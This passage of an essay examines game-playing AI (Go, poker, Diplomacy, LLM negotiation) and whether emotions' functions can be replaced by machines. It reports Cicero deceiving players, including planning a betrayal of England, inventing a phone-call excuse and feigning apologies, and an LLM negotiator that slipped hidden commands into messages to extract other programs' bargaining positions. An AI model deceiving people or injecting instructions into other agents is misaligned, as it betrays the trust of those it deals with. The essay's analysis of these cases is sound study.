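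But a human champion who lost a ring of stones that way would watch for rings in the next game. KataGo's weights were frozen, so it couldn't learn from a defeat, and it lost the same way hundreds of times in a row. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a program keep learning while its opponents look for exploits. The pain of losing may help a person remember the lesson, while a program could simply update its weights. The program would still have to learn the right lesson, and after more than a year of practice with rings, KataGo was losing to bigger ones.

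## Poker and Diplomacy: bluffing, trust and persuasion

Poker players hide their cards, so they can bluff by betting on a weak hand as if it were strong. A program can do this with arithmetic, even though bluffing looks like a test of nerve.

Suppose the pot holds $100, all the cards are out, and a player bets another $100. The opponent has a hand that beats a bluff and loses to anything else. Calling the bet wins $200 if the player is bluffing and loses $100 otherwise. If a fraction *b* of the player's bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

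200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 300*b* − 100

The opponent's average gain from calling is zero when *b*, the share of bets that are bluffs, is one third. The opponent then does equally well by calling or folding, and can't profit even from knowing how often the player bluffs. If half the bets are bluffs, the opponent gains $50 on average by calling. If only one in five is a bluff, calling loses $40 on average, so the opponent should fold, and the player's strong hands then earn nothing extra.

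The poker program Libratus worked out how often to bluff by *regret minimisation*. A program using this method plays against itself and calculates how much more each of its other options would have earned. It keeps a running total of these amounts for each option, which is all that "regret" means here, and chooses the options with the highest totals more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, its average play approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run.

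In 2017 Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which players can bet everything they have. Noam Brown, who led its development, said in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that at the end of each day the researchers gave the professionals a record of every hand Libratus had held, and the professionals still lost.

Libratus also made huge bets, which good players had avoided and associated with bad players. With $100 in the pot, a professional might bet between $25 and $150, but Libratus sometimes bet about $10,000. By the same arithmetic, almost half of such bets can be bluffs. A player with the second-best possible hand could therefore face close to a coin toss for $10,000, and Brown remembered professionals agonising for five minutes over whether to call. Professionals have since adopted such bets themselves.

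Pluribus, a later program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at six-player poker. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, note that regret minimisation has no guarantee with more than two players. They suggest that self-play was enough for Pluribus because poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate. Poker shows that a program can deceive people without feeling nervous or guilty, but it hardly tests whether a program can win their trust.

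### A game that needs allies

Diplomacy does test this. Seven players control the great powers of Europe in 1901 and compete for the map's 34 supply centres. Anyone who gets 18 wins outright. Before each set of moves, the players talk privately in pairs. They can promise anything, but no promise is binding. Then they all reveal their orders at once.

In Diplomacy, an army that attacks a defended region alone normally fails, because equal forces produce a standoff. If another unit supports it, the attack succeeds by two to one. The supporting unit can belong to another country, so players need allies, but an ally can promise support and then attack instead.

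Most games end without an outright winner. In the league where Meta tested its program, Cicero, play stopped at the end of 1908 and the players shared the score in proportion to the square of their supply centres. If five surviving players had 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, the squares would add up to 250. The leader would get 100 ÷ 250 = 40 per cent, and the two weakest would get 10 per cent each. The shares always add up to 100 per cent, so the seven players can't all gain at once, but two allies can both gain at the others' expense.

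KataGo's practice against itself left it vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. Self-play has a more basic problem in Diplomacy, because a program can learn to cooperate well with its copies and still be a bad partner for people. Similarly, two drivers who learned only from each other might settle on the left side of the road, which would work until they visited a country that drives on the right.

Bakhtin and colleagues built a self-play program that was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. It did badly in games with several people, even when nobody could talk, because it didn't behave as human allies expected. Vice reported that an early version of Cicero was so ruthless that people found it hard to work with.

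Pure imitation of people also fails. In an example from Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), a player tells the program they are glad it agreed to move its unit out of Paris, when it had made no such agreement. People in the training games wrote such messages only after reaching an agreement, so a program that only imitates them might move the unit and leave Paris undefended.

### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

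Meta's researchers had records of 125,261 online games, of which 40,408 included conversations, with nearly 13 million messages in all. They combined what Cicero learned from these games with self-play and planning. On each turn, Cicero worked roughly like this:

1. A model trained to imitate people read the board and the conversations, and gave a probability to each player's possible moves.
2. A planning program adjusted these predictions towards moves that would benefit the player making them. It then chose a move for Cicero and a move it would like its conversation partner to make. Together these formed an *intent*.
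3. A language model with 2.7 billion weights wrote several possible messages that fitted the intent.
4. Filters removed bad messages, and Cicero sent one of those that were left, or none.

To teach the language model to follow intents, the researchers first had to label each old message with the moves it was about. They trained a separate model on games where players seemed to have told the truth, and used it to infer the moves each message implied. The moves players went on to make would have been unreliable labels, because people lie and change their minds. The language model then learned to write a message when given the inferred moves. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with its partner's help, for example, it might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

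Before any filtering, experts judged 93 per cent of the resulting messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76 per cent for a version that was given neither the board nor the intent. One group of filters caught 83 per cent of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another removed messages that didn't match the intent. A third estimated how other players would react to a message and blocked it if sending it would leave Cicero worse off, for instance by warning someone of an attack.

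The planning program balanced what people usually do against what would pay. For each player it used the rule

probability of a move ∝ imitation probability × exp(*Q* ÷ λ)

Here *Q* is the move's expected value given what everyone else will probably do, and λ sets how closely the prediction sticks to human habit. The sign ∝ means that the program scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a player has two possible moves, and the one people usually choose is worth less:

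| | Usual move | Better move |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation probability | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Value (*Q*) | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction with λ = 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Prediction with λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Prediction with λ = 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

With λ = 1, the usual move gets 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.80 and the better one gets 0.2 × e¹ = 0.54. Dividing each by their total of 1.34 gives 0.60 and 0.40. The best move for one player depends on what the others do, so the program repeated the calculation many times and averaged the results.

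Cicero followed human habits much less closely when choosing its own moves than when predicting other players' moves. For its own final move, it chose the option with the highest total of *Q* + λ × log(imitation probability), with λ at only 0.003. In the example, the usual move is four times as likely under imitation, which gives it an advantage of 0.003 × log 4, or about 0.004. Cicero would therefore choose the other move if its *Q* were higher by more than that.

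The same rule served some of the functions of trust and suspicion. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which Cicero, playing France, has offered England a truce. If England agrees and promises to withdraw, Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that England will do so, and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust Cicero, Cicero predicts an attack and stays on guard. If England agrees but asks Cicero to abandon two important regions, Cicero keeps its armies there because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

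Cicero assessed another player's message without a separate lie detector, using what people usually do after sending such a message and whether that player would gain by doing something else.

### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five-minute negotiations. Its mean score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. An equal split among the seven players in a game would give each 14.3 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and it also won a tournament with 21 participants. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* pointed out that this was human-level play, short of the complete superiority that programs had reached in chess and Go.

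Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing against a program. The researchers withheld this partly because, in earlier experiments without conversation, some players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. The results therefore show how well Cicero could do when people thought it was human.

### Playing without revenge

Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion, worked on Cicero and co-authored the paper. Pradeep (2022), in *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans*, quotes him saying that many human players soften their approach or "start getting motivated by revenge and CICERO never does that". He called it ruthless in carrying out its strategy, but not in a way that annoyed people.

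A commenter in the forum discussion *Meta AI announces Cicero* described a similar observation from a video of a game with one human and six copies of Cicero. According to the video's commentator, human players who are losing tend to devote all their forces to attacking whoever betrayed them, while the bots kept pursuing their own interests.

Goff's "never" is a little too strong. In an online Q&A, the research team's account, MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero always tried to maximise its score. But if every move was worth the same, for example because it was certain to lose, it would play as a person might, "which may involve retaliating".

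This follows from the planning rule. Suppose Cicero is sure to score nothing, and people in its position attack their betrayer 80 per cent of the time. All its moves are then worth the same, so its choice depends only on how often people make each one. Cicero therefore attacks the betrayer too, imitating what looks like spite.

Cicero's calm also came from a limitation. Bakhtin and colleagues admit that it reasoned about conversation only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how its messages might affect its relationship with another player over the rest of the game. A person who sets aside a grudge for a useful alliance weighs the past against the future. Cicero didn't have to set aside a grudge, but it also couldn't predict how much resentment a message might cause later.

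Cicero's designers partly made up for this by making it mostly honest. Goff told Vice that it played better when it didn't lie. It even did better when it openly told players that it was attacking them, perhaps because they could then believe it when it promised not to. A rule of honesty can protect a player's reputation without the player having to work out how much harm a particular lie would do, and guilt may do something similar for people.

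The league also gave players little reason to take revenge. They couldn't see one another's usernames during a game, so punishing a traitor would not have deterred betrayal in the next one. If the same people met every week under their own names, a reputation for retaliating could be worth having, which is one reason some theorists regard emotions as commitment devices.

Retaliation can arise without anger. Dharna and colleagues describe experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Programs that trained independently kept betraying each other. Programs trained with LOLA, a method that accounts for how a program's moves will change what its opponent learns, came to play tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and betrays only in response to betrayal.

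### What Cicero copied from people

Cicero is weaker evidence for competence without emotion than AlphaGo Zero, because it depended on people throughout. Its language model learned from messages by people who were angry, grateful or afraid of being attacked. Its planning started from predictions of what such people would do. It learned its value function through self-play, but even there a penalty kept its play close to that of humans.

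Meta AI said in its announcement of Cicero that a Diplomacy program has to talk like a real person, "showing empathy, building relationships", or other players won't want to work with it. The researchers guided Cicero's opening messages with friendly examples written by experts. In one, Austria tells Germany that it always likes to see Germany doing well. When people compared pairs of messages, they preferred those written with such examples 73 per cent of the time.

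Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, gave Dharna and colleagues an example of how useful these manners could be. When Cicero was about to do something that would annoy an ally, its filters often rejected every honest message as harmful to its position, so it said nothing. On the next turn it might apologise for not seeing the ally's message in time. Players often accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, though it worked less well the second time. Cicero had probably learned the apology from people who used it after a silence, and it could repair an alliance this way without feeling sorry.

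The human games may also have helped Cicero deal with other people's emotions. They contained many betrayals and the reactions to them, so its predictions could allow for a wronged player retaliating. Unlike AlphaGo, which won at Go without needing to consider its opponent's feelings, Cicero needed at least to predict what people's feelings would make them do.

### Tactics or persuasion

Cicero's success doesn't show that it was good at persuading people. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the other places. The players knew that programs were taking part. They entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation, so the researchers could count a player as persuaded if they later made a move someone had suggested that wasn't in their plan.

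People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8 per cent of their messages, but people succeeded more often:

| Who tried to persuade whom | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A person tried to persuade a person | 21.1% |
| Cicero tried to persuade a person | 10.9% |
| A person tried to persuade Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero tried to persuade Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 games if every place had had an equal chance. The number of supply centres is better evidence of its strength. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres, compared with 1.0 for people. As Italy, which needs careful coordination of armies and fleets, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people averaged 3.9.

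Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games with seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages. Some sent ordinary messages, some could discuss only moves, and some sent random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, the best kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres, too few to distinguish from chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it has seen a lot of Diplomacy and "knows what moves to make".

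There is good evidence that tactics mattered most, but it doesn't show that conversation was useless. Copies of Cicero rarely persuade one another, so they had little to gain from talking. The people in the other games knew to look out for a program and became fairly good at spotting it, which may have made them harder to persuade than the unsuspecting players in Meta's league. A more direct test would be to have Cicero play unsuspecting people with its messages switched off.

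A program can also win trust through its moves. Diplodocus, another Meta program, plays a version of Diplomacy without conversation. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues about a game in which it moved into his territory and then repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it. He took this to mean it wanted to work with him. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched "a crippling attack".

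Zijlstra also thought that Diplodocus gained by taking risks that made him uncomfortable. Playing Germany, it built fleets and left its western border weak, relying on France not to attack. He suspected that copying this would raise his own average score. But he hated the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in, so he adopted only a milder version, which made his results more consistent but perhaps a little worse on average.

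### The cost of not holding a grudge

Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to mark each message they sent as true, false or neutral. People marked as false 273 of their messages to Cicero, or about 5.3 per cent, and 45 of their messages to other people, or 2.0 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to the players' belief that Cicero didn't hold grudges.

If they are right, Cicero was at a disadvantage because it lacked resentment, or appeared to. Players who expect no retaliation have less reason to be honest. Another possible explanation is that people feel less guilty about lying to a machine, in which case the players' emotions mattered rather than Cicero's lack of them. Cicero usually won anyway, and the figures don't show which explanation is correct.

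A program could respond by getting better at detecting lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses one of Cicero's own models to pick out proposals likely to be deceptive, based on what the deceiver gains and the victim loses. This is narrower than a person's suspicion, but it can work on proposals about moves because the game scores each outcome.

### Whether Cicero was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) looked at records of its games and called it "an expert liar". In one game Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

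The MetaAI_Official account, answering a question about lying, said that Cicero might change its mind about its moves but did not intentionally mislead its opponents. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero planned the attack with Germany before it made its promise to England.

The dispute is partly about what counts as lying. The Meta team was describing Cicero's design, in which messages were based on the moves the program planned at that moment. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth, which requires no intention. By that definition, they have the better case. The filter meant to catch messages that contradicted Cicero's plans missed about a third of them in a test, so Cicero could mislead someone even if it never planned to.

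Cicero's honesty controls also applied mainly to moves. After its servers went down for ten minutes, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Matching messages to intents would not have ruled out this invented excuse, because an intent contained only orders for units on the board.

Wongkamjan and colleagues found that people broke promises more often than Cicero did. Their software flagged broken promises in 1.5 per cent of the messages people sent one another and 0.76 per cent of those Cicero sent to people, though the exact rates are doubtful because only about half of the flagged cases were real. Players nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected people, so a program can keep its promises fairly well and still not be trusted.

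### Warmth between programs

Newer language models can negotiate without a separate planning program like Cicero's. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every negotiator ran on the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and faced all the others, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

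In one task, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of a chair, so each dollar one gained was a dollar the other lost. The other two tasks, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who cares most about the rent might accept a longer lease in return for lower rent.

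Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for its emphasis on warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side. The warmer negotiators reached more deals in every kind of task, even though their counterparts were also programs. They thanked their counterparts more often and used more positive language, and their counterparts rated dealing with them more highly. Where the two sides could trade concessions, the warmer negotiators also earned more points overall.

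Warmer negotiators earned these extra points by avoiding breakdowns. When negotiators reached a deal, warmer ones got less out of it and more dominant ones got more. Suppose a warm negotiator reaches a deal in 80 per cent of its negotiations and earns 50 points from each deal, while a cold one reaches a deal in 60 per cent and earns 60 points from each. If a failed negotiation earns nothing, the warm one averages 40 points per negotiation and the cold one 36.

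The negotiator that captured the most value for itself slipped commands into its messages that made other programs reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them for better terms. It ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for how its counterparts rated the experience. The best all-round entry told the model to prepare carefully by working out its goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and scored near the top both for the value it captured and for how its counterparts rated the negotiation in a questionnaire.

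These results don't prove that warmth caused the extra deals. Vaccaro and colleagues compared instructions that different people had written, and the people who asked for warmth may have done other things differently, such as telling the program to accept modest offers. A better test would change only the tone of otherwise identical instructions. The programs on both sides had also learned emotion concepts from human writing, so they may have responded well to kindness because people do.

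Still, the competition suggests that *showing* warmth can be useful in a negotiation even if neither side feels it. A chess program could ignore its opponent's feelings without playing any worse, but a negotiator needs the other side to agree, and a cold manner can prevent a deal. But each negotiation in the competition was a single encounter, so the programs never had to face a counterpart they had exploited before.

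## Which functions of emotion a closed game does not test

Theorists have described several functions of emotion, besides winning someone's agreement, that chess and Go don't test. The game never requires some of them, and the rules, the clock or the programmers handle the others. Winning therefore can't show that a machine would perform these functions without emotion.

### Interrupting a plan

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer programs had nothing like human emotion and, unlike people, did not serve many motives at once. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, replied in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) by describing how a program could have both emotions and several motives.

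Simon assumed that the mind mostly does one thing at a time. Someone walking to a distant street corner repeats two routines, walking the length of a block and crossing an intersection, until they arrive. If they get hungry on the way, eating can wait in a queue of goals, but they have to dodge a falling branch immediately. A mind therefore needs a process that keeps watch while the main task continues, and the mind must be able to drop that task when something urgent happens.

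Simon identified emotion with this interruption mechanism. Sudden noises, bodily needs and anxious memories can set it off. The interruption arouses the body, and he thought this arousal probably produces the feeling of emotion. On this view, practice should make emotion fade. A learner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled rider rarely has to and shows less emotion. By the same reasoning, emotion should be strongest in unfamiliar, fast-changing situations, and other people are the most unpredictable part of most people's surroundings.

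Nothing on a chessboard changes while a player is choosing a move. A program can also reconsider the whole position every turn, so an emergency can't interrupt it halfway through a plan. Deep Blue's "panic time" came closest to an interruption, but it responded to a falling score in the machine's own search, not to an outside event.

### Stopping, ranking goals and staying supplied

A mind also has to stop thinking at some point. Simon listed four ways a search can end: it succeeds, it finds something good enough (such as a chess move that wins at least a pawn), time runs out, or a set of methods fails. He called the last two "impatience" and "discouragement", but did not count them as emotions. A chess program that plays the best move it has found after three minutes is impatient in his sense. Elliot, Damasio's patient, seems to have lacked an effective stopping rule when he spent an afternoon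 wondering how to sort documents.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) proposed that emotions arise when something interrupts a plan or when several goals clash. Li and colleagues describe a similar computer model called EMA. It repeatedly assesses its progress, threats and the difference between predicted and actual events, and uses the results to keep, change or abandon its goals.

Chess programs trade one aim against another. Simon pointed out that even those of the 1960s weighed the safety of their pieces against control of the centre. But these aims all serve winning, and no program has to decide whether winning is worth the effort.

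AlphaZero never had to find its own electricity, so its success at closed games does not test the role of emotion in meeting bodily needs. *Is It Necessary to Integrate Evo-Devo to the Analysis and Construction of Artificial Emotional Systems?* reports that some researchers reserve the word "emotion" for machines whose decisions depend on a mechanism tied to their bodily states. Simon had already worked out what such a mechanism must do in the case of hunger. Hunger has to start early enough for the animal to find food before its reserves run out, so the right moment depends on the size of the reserves and the likely length of the search. Similarly, a robot that may need two hours to reach a charger must stop work while it still has two hours of power.

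### Picking out what is relevant

The *frame problem* began as a technical difficulty in logic. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, illustrates it with a program that makes a phone call. To be sure of reaching the right person, the program needs a statement that dialling a number doesn't change it. A program that has 100 actions and stores 1,000 facts could need up to 100,000 such statements. Logicians solved that problem with a default rule that things stay the same unless an action changes them.

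Philosophers drew a broader problem from it. Almost any fact might bear on a decision, and nobody has time to check them all. But it seems a person would have to check a fact to know it was safe to ignore.

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions resolve this difficulty by "controlling the salience of features of perception and reasoning". A frightened person, for example, notices exits and ignores the wallpaper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emotion*, emotions limit what a person takes into account and then make only a few of the remaining facts and options stand out.

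De Sousa compared emotions with an optical illusion. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal after a person has measured them, because what the person knows doesn't affect how the lines look. Emotions temporarily shut out information in a similar way, which speeds up decisions but sometimes leads to bad ones. People start learning in childhood which situations call for which emotion, and later learn from stories and art. Seager gives the example of a pilot who has learned to feel terror at a red warning light.

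The example also exposes a weakness in the theory. The light can frighten the pilot only because something in the pilot's brain has already recognised that it matters. According to the encyclopedia, Dylan Evans has objected that the theory needs to explain how emotional mechanisms recognise what matters. If the pilot's training explains it, training might make a machine equally sensitive to the light without making it afraid.

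In a board game, everything that matters is on the board, so most of the problem of deciding what is relevant is solved before play begins. AlphaGo's policy network still had to find the few moves worth examining, but it never had to determine whether the weather or the opponent's personal life was relevant.

### Making threats and promises credible

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotion has a social function. *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises his view that guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and that anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had made a related argument in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*.

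Frank called the underlying difficulty the commitment problem. Ridley (1996), in *Virtue is a grace*, explains it with a story from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper regrets his crime and would free his victim if she promised not to testify. She would gladly promise, but he knows she would have no reason to keep her word once free, so he can't let her go.

Another of Ridley's examples shows how anger could help. A farmer's neighbour lets cattle stray into the wheat, and a lawsuit would cost more than the damage. Suppose the cattle do $600 of damage a year, and suing would recover that but cost $1,000. A calm farmer won't sue, because suing would raise the loss from $600 to $1,000. The neighbour can work this out and leaves the gate open. A farmer known for a bad temper would sue anyway, so the neighbour has a reason to shut it. If the neighbour lets the cattle in anyway in a fraction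 *p* of years, the angry farmer loses an average of 1,000*p* dollars a year, which is less than the calm farmer loses as long as *p* is below 0.6.

Anger helps here only if the neighbour can recognise it in advance. *Emotions as strategic signals* also argues that Frank's theory depends on an idea in game theory, from the philosopher David Gauthier, that has met "devastating criticism". Gauthier's idea is that a rational person can adopt a policy of cooperating with others who have the same policy, and stick to it even when betrayal would bring a larger gain. Critics reply that a person who can bind herself this way is playing a different game, in which betrayal is no longer an option. That objection affects Frank's account of rationality more than his observation that people with tempers are hard to cheat.

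Ridley mentions a simpler alternative, that a reputation for honesty can be its own reward. Reputation works without emotion if people meet repeatedly or hear about one another. Emotion adds more when a betrayal would stay secret.

Chess also has threats, but they do not need anger to be credible. A player who threatens to take a queen will gain by taking it, and the opponent can see that on the board.

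### Who does the work in a game

| Function | Theorist | Who performs it in chess or Go | Does Diplomacy bring it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting a plan | Simon | Nobody, because the position can't change while a player is choosing a move | Partly: a message can upset a plan before orders are due |
| Picking out what is relevant | De Sousa | The rules and the programmers, although the program finds the promising moves | Partly: any remark might matter |
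| Ending deliberation | Simon | The clock, and the programmers who decide how to use it | No: the deadline does it |
| Choosing and ranking goals | Oatley and Johnson-Laird | The rules define a win, and the programmers or the training reward make it the goal | No: the scoring system sets the goal |
| Keeping a body or budget in order | Simon, Damasio | Nobody, apart from managing time on the clock, while engineers keep the machine running | No |
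| Making threats and promises credible | Frank | Nobody, because neither player can gain from a deal | **Yes** |

Even in Diplomacy, Cicero's designers met some of these demands for it, by making it mostly honest and filtering its messages.

### A chess move and a day in a shop

Suppose a chess engine's opponent has just attacked its queen, left a pawn undefended and exposed their own king. The engine examines replies to all three and scores each in pawns. Moving the queen to safety is worth +0.2, taking the pawn loses the queen and is worth −8, and attacking the king is worth +1.5, so the engine attacks the king. It can compare responses to three very different developments because it scores them all on the same scale.

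Suppose the manager of a small shop is writing the weekend rota when her main supplier cancels Friday's delivery. A customer with a broken heater threatens to sue. Then a landlord offers her the larger premises next door, provided she decides by five o'clock.

She first has to judge whether any of this should interrupt her work on the rota. The cancelled delivery should, partly because an empty shop needs fewer staff. Replacement stock would cost $5,000 and the deposit on the new premises $6,000, and she has $8,000 in the bank, so she can't pay for both. She could telephone wholesalers all day in search of a better price, and nobody will tell her when to stop. No one can look up whether she wants a bigger shop, more time at home or a quiet life.

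The manager faces Frank's problem from the other side. The heater cost $300, and suing over it would cost the customer more, so a calm customer would let the matter drop. The manager has to judge how angry this one is. Suppose a refund would settle the dispute and a lawsuit would cost the shop $900. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the customer will sue, refusing would cost her 0.6 × $900 = $540 on average, so she should pay the $300. If the chance is 10 per cent, refusing would cost only $90 on average, so she should refuse.

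A program could do all this arithmetic. It could also choose well among the manager's options if somebody first listed them, estimated the chances and decided what the shop was for, but that person would have done much of the manager's job. Her emotions may or may not help her do it. Alarm might get her to the telephone quickly, but fury at the supplier might waste the morning. Simon noted that an alarm that keeps going off can prevent any organised response to its cause.

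### Three sceptics

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa would object to treating these functions individually. In a 2017 essay, excerpted that year in MindBlog's *Do intelligent robots need emotion?*, he argued that emotion is not neatly divided from perception, reasoning and action in the brain, and that engineers should therefore build it into a robot's whole design instead of adding it as a separate component. In *Robot Cognition Requires Thinking and Feeling*, he doubted that true intelligence could exist without emotion to establish what matters to the individual. His claim explicitly excluded the kind of intelligence used to win at chess or Go, so AlphaGo's victories are not evidence against it.

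His examples are weaker than his general claim. In one, a driver's car breaks down in the desert, and urgency makes the driver look for a quick fix, while a calm AI might waste time on a proper repair. Conscious Entities' *Getting Emotional* (2018) found this unconvincing, and simple arithmetic supports the criticism. If the water will last eight hours, and a proper repair takes ten hours but a quick one takes one, a planner that knows these figures will choose the quick repair. The planner does need a deadline and a wish to get out alive, or at least a goal with the same effect.

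Pessoa's general claim is harder to dismiss, because replacing each function separately might not produce a system that works as a whole. But his evidence is about brains, and a robot's alarms, memory and goals could be just as closely connected without resembling human emotion.

Experiments with emotion-like components don't settle the question either. Li and colleagues describe a memory network that tagged stored items with emotional information. It scored 51.1 per cent on one dataset, against 46.1 per cent without the tags, but the task was to recognise emotional expressions, so emotional information had an obvious use. In another experiment they cite, people found a robot that apologised and showed emotion more personable, but it took much longer to finish an assembly task.

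Hubert Dreyfus's objection concerned relevance. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that optimists about AI had to show that the human context of a problem could "either be ignored or programmed". Programmers can ignore the context in chess and Go but not in everyday life, and Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write it all down. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* gives the example of choosing a present, where people know roughly what is suitable without consulting a list of rules.

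Machine learning has since provided another possibility. A network like AlphaGo's can learn from examples what is worth considering. In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, Dreyfus observed that computers did best at abstract logic and worst at abilities people share with animals, such as recognising patterns. That was a fair description of the programs he knew, but pattern recognition became one of AlphaGo's strengths. His demand still applies when games are used as evidence, because a machine that learns what is relevant in Go has learned it only for Go.

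The philosopher John Haugeland made the most fundamental complaint in a 1979 essay, where he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland’s understanding*, explains that the essay treats chess as a simple case because its rules settle in advance what counts as a sensible move. But language requires applying common sense afresh to every sentence. If someone leaves a raincoat in the bathtub "because it was still wet", a reader has to know that "it" means the raincoat, not the tub.

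Understanding a story requires more. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* reproduces one in which a man called Khoja sees the moon in a well and tries to pull it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock and comes loose, and he falls on his back. He then sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having rescued it. Nothing in the story states that he saw a reflection, so a reader has to work out what he believes.

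Lemelin grants that language models now meet these demands, but he thinks they still fail Haugeland's last condition, which is to care about who one is. Haugeland held that only a being with that concern can care about guilt, folly or self-respect, and that only such a being can truly read. But if language models lack that concern, their skill with language strengthens the argument from Deep Blue, because it means that a machine that doesn't care can do much that once seemed to require caring, whether or not "understanding" is the right word for what it does.

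In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, Haugeland rejected the idea that a system of priorities could replace caring. A computer can let an important program block a less important one, but it can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. A person can refuse an order out of love or conscience, and Haugeland thought it "absurd, and even vile" to describe this as following a higher-priority rule.

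Refusal in this sense is certainly missing from chess. AlphaZero can't decide that a game isn't worth winning, whereas the shop manager can close early to look after a sick child. A machine might be able to refuse if that means setting aside an instruction for the sake of something else it values. If refusal requires a choice with no mechanism behind it, it isn't clear that people can do it either. Epoché Magazine (2023) accepts much of Haugeland's view but suggests that engineers might eventually make computers give a damn by making them more responsive to limits such as finite time.

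### Engineering a function or renaming emotion

Engineers can reply that they already build many of these functions. An operating system lets an urgent task interrupt another, and a scheduler decides what runs next. In the 1960s, Simon could point to EPAM, a program that simulated people memorising syllables and broke off learning one syllable when the next appeared.

Building an interrupt is easy compared with deciding what should trigger it. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. Seager recounts that the car's software determined at the last second that emergency braking was needed, but that this function was switched off because it reacted to too many harmless things, such as plastic bags. The human supervisor was distracted. An interrupt therefore depends on a solution to the problem of relevance, and chess does not test for the interrupt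 or the solution.

Whether a working interrupt would be an emotion depends on the definition. The current entry on emotion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three traditions, which treat emotions as experiences, as evaluations or as motivations. If an emotion is an experience, an alarm that nobody feels isn't one, and the engineers have shown that interruption doesn't require emotion. Simon equated emotion with the interruption mechanism, so by his definition they have built a rudimentary emotion. Borotschnig takes a middle position, and neither a variable labelled "fear" nor an ordinary scheduler would meet his conditions.

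For most of these functions, it matters little whether the mechanism that performs them is called an emotion. A robot that recharges in time doesn't run out of power, whether or not anyone calls its low-battery signal hunger. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that something other than human emotion can produce the same result.

Credible threats are different because making them requires some of the behaviour that makes anger dangerous. A machine that relied on Frank's solution would sometimes have to carry out a threat when doing so left it worse off, or nobody would believe the next one. To the person it punished, this would look much like revenge, even if the machine felt nothing. Its designers could instead make its promises credible with, for example, an enforceable contract or a deposit held by a third party. These would serve some of the functions of guilt and anger without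 giving the machine a reason to retaliate.

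## How far game methods have carried into open-ended tasks

Since 2024, AI companies have applied reinforcement learning, the method used to train AlphaZero, to mathematics, programming and office work. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. So far the method has worked best on tasks where a program can check an answer almost as reliably as it can detect checkmate in chess.

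### From board positions to proofs

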